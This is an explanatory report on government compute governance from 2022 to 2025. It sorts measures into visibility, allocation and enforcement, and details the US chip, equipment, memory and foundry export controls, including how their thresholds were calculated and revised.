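# Visibility, allocation and enforcement in government compute policies, 2022 to 2025

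## Computing power as a policy lever and the three functions

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations and, by extension, the chips themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need large amounts of it to train a model, which means adjusting the model on data until it performs well, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Between 2022 and 2025, governments tried to govern AI through compute. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to China, ordered developers to report very large training runs, proposed identity checks on foreign customers of cloud companies and drew up country-by-country limits on chip exports. The US, Britain and the European Union also paid for public computers for researchers.

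These measures all involve compute but have little else in common. A reporting duty gives officials information, while a public computer gives a university chips that it could not otherwise afford. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts what governments can do with compute into three functions: visibility, allocation and enforcement. The paper has nineteen authors, several of whom were then at OpenAI, which would itself be subject to many of these policies. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, says that suspicion about this is healthy and that not every author endorses every statement.

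### Chips, data centers and rented computing power

An AI chip is a processor that can do many simple calculations at the same time, which is mostly what training and running a model requires. AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia's H100 is the chip that others are usually compared with, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Sastry and colleagues estimated that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

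Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which developers link with fast cables inside a data center, an industrial building or group of buildings with its own large supply of power and cooling. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, the largest site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

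The company that trains a model often doesn't own the chips. It rents time on them from a cloud company and sends data and instructions over a network, an arrangement policy writers call remote access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and all of them except Meta rent part of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The split between owner and user complicates any rule about chips. A government that knows who bought every chip may still not know who is training what on them, and a rule about shipping chips abroad does not by itself cover a foreign customer who rents chips that stay in the country.

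Officials care about compute because more of it has reliably produced more capable models. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, so most of the growth came from developers buying or renting more of them.

### Four properties

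Compute, data, algorithms and skilled people are all important to AI, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the others because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain. They rated each input on these four properties, and only compute scored "high" on all of them. The ratings are their own judgment, though the reasons behind them are easy to check.

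Large data centers are detectable partly because they give off so much heat that operators have to install rows of chillers outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its researchers compare these images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Detection has probably become easier since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a 20,000-chip cluster drawing a little over 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what New Carlisle can now draw. But a photograph of a building shows little about the work inside it. Most large data centers hold ordinary hardware, and an owner who wanted to hide a site could build it underground at extra cost.

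Excludability means that whoever holds a resource can keep others from using it. The holder of a chip can unplug it or disconnect it from the network, and while one customer is using its capacity, no other customer can. Software can't be controlled this way, because anyone who has a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

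Chips also have published specifications, so one can add up a fleet of different models. Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Compute is easily quantifiable for anyone who has the inventory, but outsiders rarely do. Epoch AI has to infer many developers' holdings from electricity use and spending, with wide margins of error. A reporting duty exists to make owners disclose what they hold.

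The clearest case of a concentrated supply chain is lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet kind needed for the most advanced chips. ASML's customer TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, held about 90 percent of the market for making other firms' advanced chips in 2020. A few governments can therefore reach most of the world's supply through a few firms on their own territory. The market shares in the 2024 paper are now several years old, and one may mislead because Nvidia's share of over 90 percent covers only data-center GPUs. It leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs, whose total capacity Epoch AI put at nearly 4 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that the share held by the same five American companies rose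 from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

None of the four properties is guaranteed to hold. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires, and some worrying systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any moment will still need the most compute, so governments can still monitor the few leading developers. That seems right, but it doesn't help with a danger that arises at a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, because the cost of reaching that level falls every year. *Beyond Training* (2026) also objects that developers now get more of a model's ability from compute used while the model is running, which rules based only on training compute miss. Both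 objections affect how long the lever will work, but not what kind of lever each policy was.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues define visibility as "the ability to understand how actors use, develop, and deploy AI", including which actors matter most at the frontier. Their examples are estimates from public information, mandatory reports on large training runs, an international register of chips, and ways of monitoring what a data center is computing without reading its customers' data. These measures give the government information without changing who has chips.

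Allocation, in their words, steers AI by "changing the distribution of AI capabilities among different actors and projects". A government can subsidize compute for medical research or for poorer countries. More ambitiously, it could buy a reserve of chips and release them slowly to set the pace of the whole field, or join other governments in building a single shared international laboratory.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines enforcement as "the ability to respond to violations of norms or laws related to AI". It mentions civil and criminal penalties, but the four mechanisms it discusses are mostly technical. A chip might be unable to connect to more than a set number of others, or stop working when its digital license expires. A large training run might start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. A cloud company might cut off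 a customer who had not submitted a safety audit. The paper calls this kind of enforcement highly speculative, so its list is a weak guide to what governments could do between 2022 and 2025. For those years, enforcement has to mean mainly conventional inspections, investigations and penalties.

The scheme has no official standing. In a footnote, the paper calls it "a bespoke taxonomy", developed by trial and error to organize a large set of policy ideas, and says that the categories overlap. Its example is a government that uses allocation for enforcement by withholding compute from someone who has broken a norm. Later papers use different categories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and *Beyond Training* uses the same three headings. Neither includes allocation, which is reasonable in a catalogue of technical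 controls but would leave no category for a public supercomputer.

### Where an export ban belongs

The overlap matters mainly because it affects the most prominent policy of the period, and the way American export rules work explains why it does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates exports of most commercial goods, including "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Some exports require a license, which is the government's case-by-case permission, given before shipment, to send an item to a particular destination or user. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item's technical characteristics, the country, the buyer and the intended use. Most sales, 95 percent according to the International Trade Administration's *US export licenses*, do not. A ban can simply be a license requirement combined with a policy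 of refusing licenses. BIS often acts through an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency has answered the public's comments on it. Sastry and colleagues quote one such rule on chips, in which BIS asked the public for technical ideas for stopping buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful models.

A ban on selling chips to a country could count as either allocation or enforcement. Sastry and colleagues discuss it under allocation, as "negative redistribution", meaning that it makes compute harder for chosen countries to get. The fit is slightly awkward, because their main examples of allocation are public supercomputers and the sharing of time on them. In another footnote, under enforcement, they say export controls are "arguably (at least partially)" an example of using allocation against likely or past rule-breakers. Their definition of enforcement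 also varies. It is the ability to respond to violations in one place, to "prevent or respond to" them in another, and to ensure compliance in a summary diagram. A ban on a country that has broken no rule does not meet the first definition, but could meet the other two if they are read generously.

The shorter versions separate the three functions even less clearly. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists "limit access" as a way both to shape allocation and to enforce rules, and mentions the chip controls on China in its paragraph on enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) counts chip export restrictions, licensing and identity checks on customers as "proactive" enforcement, and seizures and fines as "reactive" enforcement. Heim and colleagues use identity checks as a standard example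 of visibility, so the same measure is classified differently depending on the author.

Al Ramiah and colleagues defend the wide usage of "enforcement" by comparing chip restrictions to tax withholding. Tax authorities pursue unpaid tax, but they also have employers withhold tax from wages, which removes the chance to evade it. Similarly, a chip restriction prevents a forbidden training run before anyone can start it. The comparison works where a law already forbids certain training runs, as the global ceiling on training that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would. It works much less well for a ban on sales to a country. Withholding carries out a tax code that already binds the worker, whereas the foreign buyer of a chip was under no earlier duty that the ban carries out. The ban is itself the rule, and someone has to catch the sellers who break it.

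Sastry and colleagues offer a better reason to separate allocation from enforcement, although they don't use it for this purpose. They write that allocation depends on reliable advance information about who is likely to do harm. It acts on a forecast about a country or company and burdens everyone the forecast covers, including harmless researchers, whereas enforcement acts on conduct. A government can be very active in allocation and nearly idle in enforcement. Under the wide usage of "enforcement", nobody would notice, because each new ban would count as more enforcement even if no official ever checked where the chips went. Everyday administrative language also separates the two. The University of Washington's short glossary entry *Bureau of Industry and Security BIS* lists regulating exports and enforcing export control as separate tasks of the agency.

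### How to sort a measure

From here on, enforcement means only preventing, detecting or punishing breaches of an existing rule. Allocation includes both supply, where a government provides compute or pays for it, and denial, where a rule keeps compute from named countries, companies or uses.

A measure's function depends on what it changes directly. Visibility measures change what the state knows, allocation measures change who gets compute, and enforcement measures change what happens to those who break a rule. Only direct effects count, because almost any measure affects all three in the end. Officials will eventually learn something about smuggling from a ban, for example, but that does not make the ban a visibility measure. A measure can have more than one function. An inspection that turns up a breach both informs the state and enforces the rule, and barring a company from buying chips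 because it lied on a form both denies it compute and punishes it.

This report also records how far each measure got, since governments announce far more than they carry out. A measure is proposed when a government has published it without giving it legal force, and adopted once it has that force (or, for a public computer, once the government has committed the money). It has operated if officials have used it by collecting data, deciding licenses, imposing penalties or giving researchers time on a public computer. It has lapsed if a government has withdrawn it, repealed it or let it expire, whether or not it ever operated.

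Suppose a country passes a law requiring a ministry permit to buy more than 2,000 AI chips. Applicants must name the company's owners and the building where the chips will be housed. The ministry will refuse permits to online casinos. Anyone who buys without a permit faces a fine. A newspaper might call the whole law a crackdown, and in the broad sense of the word, all of it would count as "enforcement" from the first day.

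The law has three functions. The application form gives the ministry a list of large buyers and their locations, which is visibility. Refusing casinos is allocation, because it denies them chips even though they have broken no rule. Only the fine is enforcement. Suppose that in the first year the ministry receives 60 applications, approves 55 and turns down five casinos, but hires no inspectors and fines nobody. Visibility and allocation have then operated, while enforcement has only been adopted. If a casino buys 3,000 chips through a front company in the second year, the ministry's list will be wrong and nobody there will know. If a new government repeals the law in the third year, all three functions will end, including enforcement, which was never used.

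## Export bans on AI chips

The best-known compute policy of the period began on October 7, 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China and announced that it would normally refuse one. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and surveil its own citizens. Older controls mostly depended on the exporter knowing that a buyer had a forbidden purpose. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industry, had made such purposes too hard to detect, so the new rule applied to the whole country. It also restricted chipmaking equipment to keep China from producing the chips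 itself.

### How the 2022 rule worked

The rule added an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of restricted goods. The entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but excluding traffic to ordinary working memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. BIS presumably included communication speed because chips training the same large model have to keep exchanging results. A companion entry covered computers and circuit boards containing such a chip, so sellers could not avoid the controls by installing the chips in a server first.

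The rule targeted China, though the new entries also covered Iran, Syria and North Korea through existing anti-terrorism controls. BIS would review applications to sell these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. It promised case-by-case review only for chipmaking goods going to factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the US or a friendly country. The few remaining exemptions let the US government ship items to itself and let companies repair equipment and update software that had reached China lawfully. Chips that Chinese companies had bought before the rule therefore kept working, with the manufacturer's support.

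Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they can go from there to China without entering the US. A rule that covered only shipments from the US would have missed most of the trade. BIS therefore used a "foreign direct product rule", which treats some foreign-made goods as if they were American. The rule covered a chip made abroad if the chip, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, was the direct product of certain American technology or software. It applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to China, or into a computer that was going there. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, so the rule gave BIS authority over chips from nearly all of them.

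Chinese companies could also have designed their own chips and paid a foreign factory to make them. To stop this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to send a chip design from China to any destination if a company headquartered in China had developed it with specified American software. A foreign factory that accepted an unlicensed design would be breaking American law. BIS also applied a stricter version of the foreign product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on its blacklist, the Entity List. They included seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

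A separate provision covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second (or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits) within 41,600 cubic feet. Anyone who knew that a listed item would go into such a machine in China needed a license, even if the item was not an advanced chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued these controls as an interim final rule, and the chip entry took effect on October 21, 2022. BIS responded to complaints about the short notice in its revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wrote that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. This is a fair point, because a ban on durable goods affects only future purchases, so longer notice lets buyers stockpile more before it takes effect.

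### Total processing performance

The 2022 measure of speed turned out to be hard to apply. Commenters pointed out that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no agreed definition either. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this. It considered publishing a practical manual, then decided to rewrite the measure with help from its technical advisory committee. The result was total processing performance, or TPP:

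TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and training a neural network consists largely of repeating this step. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers by convention count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their totals.

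A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has an advertised speed of 300 trillion operations per second, because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 300 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP (600 × 8). Many chips can do both and run about twice as fast at half the precision, so multiplying by bit length keeps manufacturers from escaping the limit by choosing which speed to quote. If the results differ between precisions, the highest counts. Exporters must use the speed for dense calculations, not the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros.

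The rewrite also settled which bit length to use when calculating a chip's score. The 2022 text used the bit length of the largest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but store the running sum in 32 bits, so an exporter could have read the old text as doubling the chip's score. The new text counts only the inputs to the multiplication.

### The A100, the A800 and the H20

Three Nvidia chips show how the thresholds worked and how the company designed around them. BIS sets the thresholds, but exporters classify their own products, so the chip figures here are commonly reported specifications rather than government figures.

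The A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. That put it 4 percent above the TPP threshold and exactly at the data-transfer threshold, so BIS probably set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, a third slower than the original. It is otherwise nearly the same, with an unchanged TPP of 4,992. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both the TPP and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without a license. How much the slower link slowed training depended on how well engineers could arrange the work to reduce traffic between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability"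 to those inside it.

The October 2023 revision, which took effect on November 17, removed the link-speed condition. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough by itself, so the controls now covered the A800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in one reply to a commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the new entry has no such test, and the agency's press release announced its removal.

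Dropping link speed left another way around the rule. A manufacturer could divide one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sell them together. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the second new measure, performance density, as a response to this workaround. The formula is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimeters. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding a large piece of cheap, older silicon. Three small chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and a die of 200 square millimeters, add up to the old limit of 4,800. The revised entry covers each of them, because it applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and each has a density of 8 (1,600 divided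 by 200). A chip with a TPP of 1,599 is still outside the entry, however small its die, but a developer using such chips needs more of them and more cabling, and loses more time to communication between chips.

The revision also created a lower tier. *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes the tiers as separating the most powerful data-center chips from weaker ones that could still train large AI systems. A chip belongs to the lower tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which covers most gaming hardware.

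Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of 2.9. It met only one of the two conditions in each of the lower tier's tests, because its TPP was 32 points too low for the first test and its density was too low for the second. It therefore needed no license under either test.

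| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Link speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| License for China under the October 2022 thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| License for China under the October 2023 thresholds | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the two workarounds, the A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance, while the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's, so a Chinese developer would need between six and seven H20s to match one H100 in raw arithmetic. The density limit also makes such lower-performance chips expensive to manufacture, because they use a lot of silicon for modest performance. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a die larger than about 750 square millimeters to stay out of the lower tier.

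A chip's performance also depends on the speed of its links and memory, and the H20 is faster than the A100 in both. Link speed no longer counted under the rule, and neither version of the entry limited memory speed, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model for users. The thresholds suited the training of large models, the main concern in 2022, much better than inference. The H20 remained free of the license requirement until 2025, when the US government began deciding sales of it, and later of the more powerful H200, case by case.

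### Some 40 more countries

The 2022 rule also had a geographic weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using or operating data centers outside China. It also worried about diversion through third countries, particularly those whose companies and researchers worked closely with China on AI.

BIS therefore extended the license requirement to some 40 more countries by applying it to three of its existing country groups: countries that raise national security concerns, countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It left out any country that was also on its lists of close partners.

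Under the license requirement, BIS would presume denial for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, but approval for most of the added countries. Buyers in those added countries had to wait for permission but could expect to get it, so the added licenses served more to let officials ask where the chips were really going than to block sales.

BIS would presume denial in the added countries too if a buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. In Vietnam, for example, an American-owned data center would probably get a license to buy chips, but a Chinese-owned one could expect a refusal. A further provision applied everywhere else, including in allied countries, when the seller knew that the customer was such a company. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese cloud companies from building data centers abroad and training models there.

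The export controls left remote access largely unrestricted, so a Chinese developer could still rent time on someone else's chips. A commenter had raised this problem after the 2022 rule. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public whether cloud companies should have to identify their customers.

### Effects on Chinese developers

For about a year after the October 2022 export ban, Chinese developers could still buy the A800, which matched the banned A100 in arithmetic performance, so the ban did not immediately cut off their access to leading chips. They could also keep using the A800s they had bought after BIS closed the gap in November 2023. Models that Chinese companies trained in 2023, or later on that stock, therefore provide little evidence of what a tight ban would do. Evaluators should expect the policy's effect to grow gradually after the revision, as the old chips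 aged and foreign competitors moved to newer ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. If China had owned all the rest, the five companies would still have held about 1.7 times as much as China in early 2024 and 2.4 times as much at the end of 2025. The true ratios must be higher, because the rest also includes compute owned by Europe, the Gulf states and every other American company.

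The numbers are consistent with an effective ban but don't prove that it worked. The five companies also pulled ahead of European and smaller American owners, who could buy all the chips they could afford, so the five companies' spending must explain much of the change. Isolating the ban's effect would require comparing China with an unrestricted country that had similar demand and money, and no such country exists. Epoch AI also counts chips by owner rather than by user, so it misses any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Because it weights chips by peak speed, a million H20s would count as only about 150,000 H100s, although they would be more useful than that for running models.

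Those who think the bans worked can argue that a fixed threshold becomes more restrictive as chips improve. In 2022 the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a license matched the A100 in processing performance. After the 2023 revision, the best such chip had about 15 percent of the H100's performance, and that percentage would fall as Nvidia released faster chips for other markets, even if the rule stayed the same. One commenter cited by the Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that the pressure on China would mount as foreign chips outpaced those its developers could get.

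The opposing view is that the bans created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Before 2022, a Chinese company that wanted the fastest chip bought it from Nvidia, and a domestic rival had little chance of winning the customers and revenue it needed to improve. Commenters told BIS that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap, and one wrote that the 2022 rule had already given China's materials suppliers a significant boost. Others worried that US companies would lose Chinese revenue that they reinvest in research, and that foreign manufacturers might remove American components from their products to avoid the rules.

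BIS acknowledged that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and explained that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make. It also argued that restrictions should be paired with support for American industry, such as the $52 billion that Congress had appropriated for semiconductors. The case for the ban therefore depends on how soon China can make comparable chips in large numbers, which BIS doesn't fully control. If China could do so within a few years, the ban would mainly have moved sales from Nvidia to Chinese companies.

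Another commenter predicted that China would probably develop the chips it needed, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline", which would make both views right. A ban can hold developers back while domestic chips are scarce and also speed up domestic chip production. The two sides disagree mostly about timing. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive will accept faster substitution later in exchange for a lead now, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades may not.

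It is also uncertain how much the bans caused Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2022 that Beijing was already putting vast resources into military modernization and had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. China would have subsidized its chipmakers anyway. But the bans probably added to demand for domestic chips, because losing access to better chips makes private companies buy inferior ones in a way that subsidies don't. Whether Chinese factories could meet that demand depended largely on the equipment they could get.

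BIS said the bans were meant to hold back weapons and surveillance. None of this evidence tests whether they did, because shares of the world's AI compute measure neither and may be only loosely connected to them. One commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China. BIS replied that this might be true of some weapons, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. A weapons laboratory also needs far fewer chips than a company training frontier models, and a government can supply it first. The bans could therefore severely constrain Chinese AI companies while barely affecting the users BIS named.

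### Denial, with some visibility attached

The chip rules are a form of allocation, specifically denial, because they rest on a forecast about a country rather than a particular buyer's conduct. A Chinese hospital that wants H100s to read medical scans faces the same presumption of denial as a missile designer. On the scale used in this report, the rules count as having operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put them into effect and, when it revised them, cited its experience of administering and enforcing them. BIS was still adjusting the chip entry in early 2025, when its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended the entry in January and a correction followed in February.

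The rules also gave the government some visibility, at first only as a by-product, because license applicants have to describe the goods and the buyer. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the new chip controls would bring in 1,600 additional applications a year. But officials learn less from the ban about computing in China as it becomes more effective. Sellers who expect a refusal have little reason to apply, and Chinese companies that switch to domestic chips never appear in the license records.

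In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added measures whose direct purpose was to gather information. Sellers could ship lower-tier data-center chips to China without a license if they notified BIS first. BIS and other departments then had 25 days to assess the security risk and object. Exporters also had to identify restricted chips on commercial invoices and, for computers and other equipment containing them, in electronic customs filings. BIS gave transparency as a reason for both labeling requirements. These measures provided only limited visibility. A seller had to give notice only before the first shipment under a purchase order, and nobody had to report a resale inside China. Officials could learn, for example, that a Shenzhen company had ordered 5,000 chips, but not whether it still had them a year later or what it was using them for.

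The public learned even less. It can read the thresholds to the second decimal place but can't routinely see how often BIS made an exception. When a commenter asked for statistics on pending, refused and conditional licenses, BIS answered that the law generally requires it to keep such information confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest.

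## Export controls on chipmaking equipment, memory and foundries

A ban on chips leaves China free to make its own, so the United States also restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment, the engineers who keep it running and, from December 2024, the memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025 it tightened the rules for foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, because Chinese companies were getting advanced chips made abroad.

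Denying equipment works more slowly than denying chips. If BIS blocks a shipment of chips, the buyer may be short of compute within months, whereas blocking a machine has no effect on chip supply until the factory would have opened, after which the buyer loses many years of the machine's output. A wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips, has room for about 60 AI chips the size of Nvidia's H20. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month would make about 300,000 working chips a month if half of them worked. Machines already in China keep running, and engineers can often make denser chips on older machines by adding steps, though this causes more defects. Equipment controls are thus more likely to make advanced chips scarce and expensive than to stop production.

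The United States alone can't keep chipmaking equipment out of China. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the machines that deposit and etch thin layers on a wafer, but Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them, and the most advanced lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. A purely American ban would shift sales to foreign rivals while China kept building chip factories.

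### Machines and engineers

The October 2022 rule put certain deposition machines on the control list. It also required a license for any item under American export jurisdiction if the seller knew that it would go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or below. The rule set separate limits for memory. Nanometer figures now mainly label manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for denser circuits.

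BIS also restricted what "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, could do for such factories anywhere in the world, even when no American-controlled product was involved, according to a law-firm alert on Mondaq (2023). ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The restriction could affect machines that China already owned, because chipmaking equipment needs regular maintenance and spare parts. The chip bans had no similar effect on chips already in China, because chips work for years without servicing by the manufacturer.

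Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. From July 23, Japan required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with easier procedures for friendly destinations. The Dutch rule took effect on September 1 and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits by shining deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. Neither government named China. The Dutch had withheld permission to export ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, so the newer controls applied to the next-best technology.

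The American revision of October 2023 covered more immersion machines than the Dutch rule. It classified them by overlay, the error in aligning one layer of a chip with the layer beneath. The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less, while the American one also covered those between 1.50 and 2.4. To reach machines built in the Netherlands, BIS dropped its usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so a foreign machine in the added range fell under American rules if it contained any American content and was going to a factory making advanced chips. Mondaq notes an exception for machines from a country that controlled them itself. Allied governments could therefore license the machines themselves or leave the decision to the United States. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing of the two ASML models affected.

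Chinese factories bought heavily while the allies delayed. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders for factories making less advanced chips, so stockpiling may explain only part of the rise. But the delay gave Chinese buyers many months to obtain machines that later rules would have blocked.

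### Memory and the December 2024 rule

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), released by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on December 2, put more equipment under export controls and extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made machines going to certain Chinese factories. BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it judged to have adequate controls. It also clarified its controls on software keys, which unlock the programs that chip designers and factories use. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes eight new "red flags", or warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping, and an exception that allowed limited sales to less advanced factories.

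The most important addition for AI was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make nearly all of it. The new control applied to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area, which included all HBM then in production. A Chinese company that produced a good processor might therefore still lack the memory to make it useful. HBM inside a finished AI chip was subject to the rules for that chip instead, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which the chip thresholds did not cover.

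China could still try to make HBM itself, and a mistake in the equipment rules made this easier. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had defined advanced working memory by an 18-nanometer threshold. In December 2024 it replaced this with limits on cell size and density from an industry roadmap. The roadmap's figures were based on a theoretical chip, and the memory that factories made at this level had larger cells. Six weeks later BIS raised the limit on cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometers and lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, which brought additional memory factories under the controls.

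### TSMC-made chips in Huawei's processors

None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from having its chips made in Taiwan under another company's name. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had been unable to order chips lawfully from TSMC since 2020, when the US extended its controls to foreign foundries that used American technology to make Huawei's chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC had reported the problem to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported government officials' estimate that TSMC had made more than two million such dies.

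TSMC could have missed the problem because it wasn't required to check a chip's performance itself. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of designs with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. It found that a designer could misstate a chip's performance, that contracts might bar the foundry from studying the design, and that performance was hard to judge from a design file. A designer could also order small dies from a foundry and pay another company to combine them into one powerful chip.

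### How the foundry rule works

The foundry rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that any processor they want to ship of the 16/14-nanometer generation or below is a restricted data-center chip. (A packager tests finished dies and puts them in the housing that connects them to other parts.) The law firm WSGR described the result as a worldwide licensing requirement. Most such chips go into phones, cars and other products that BIS did not want to restrict, so the rule offered several ways to overcome the presumption.

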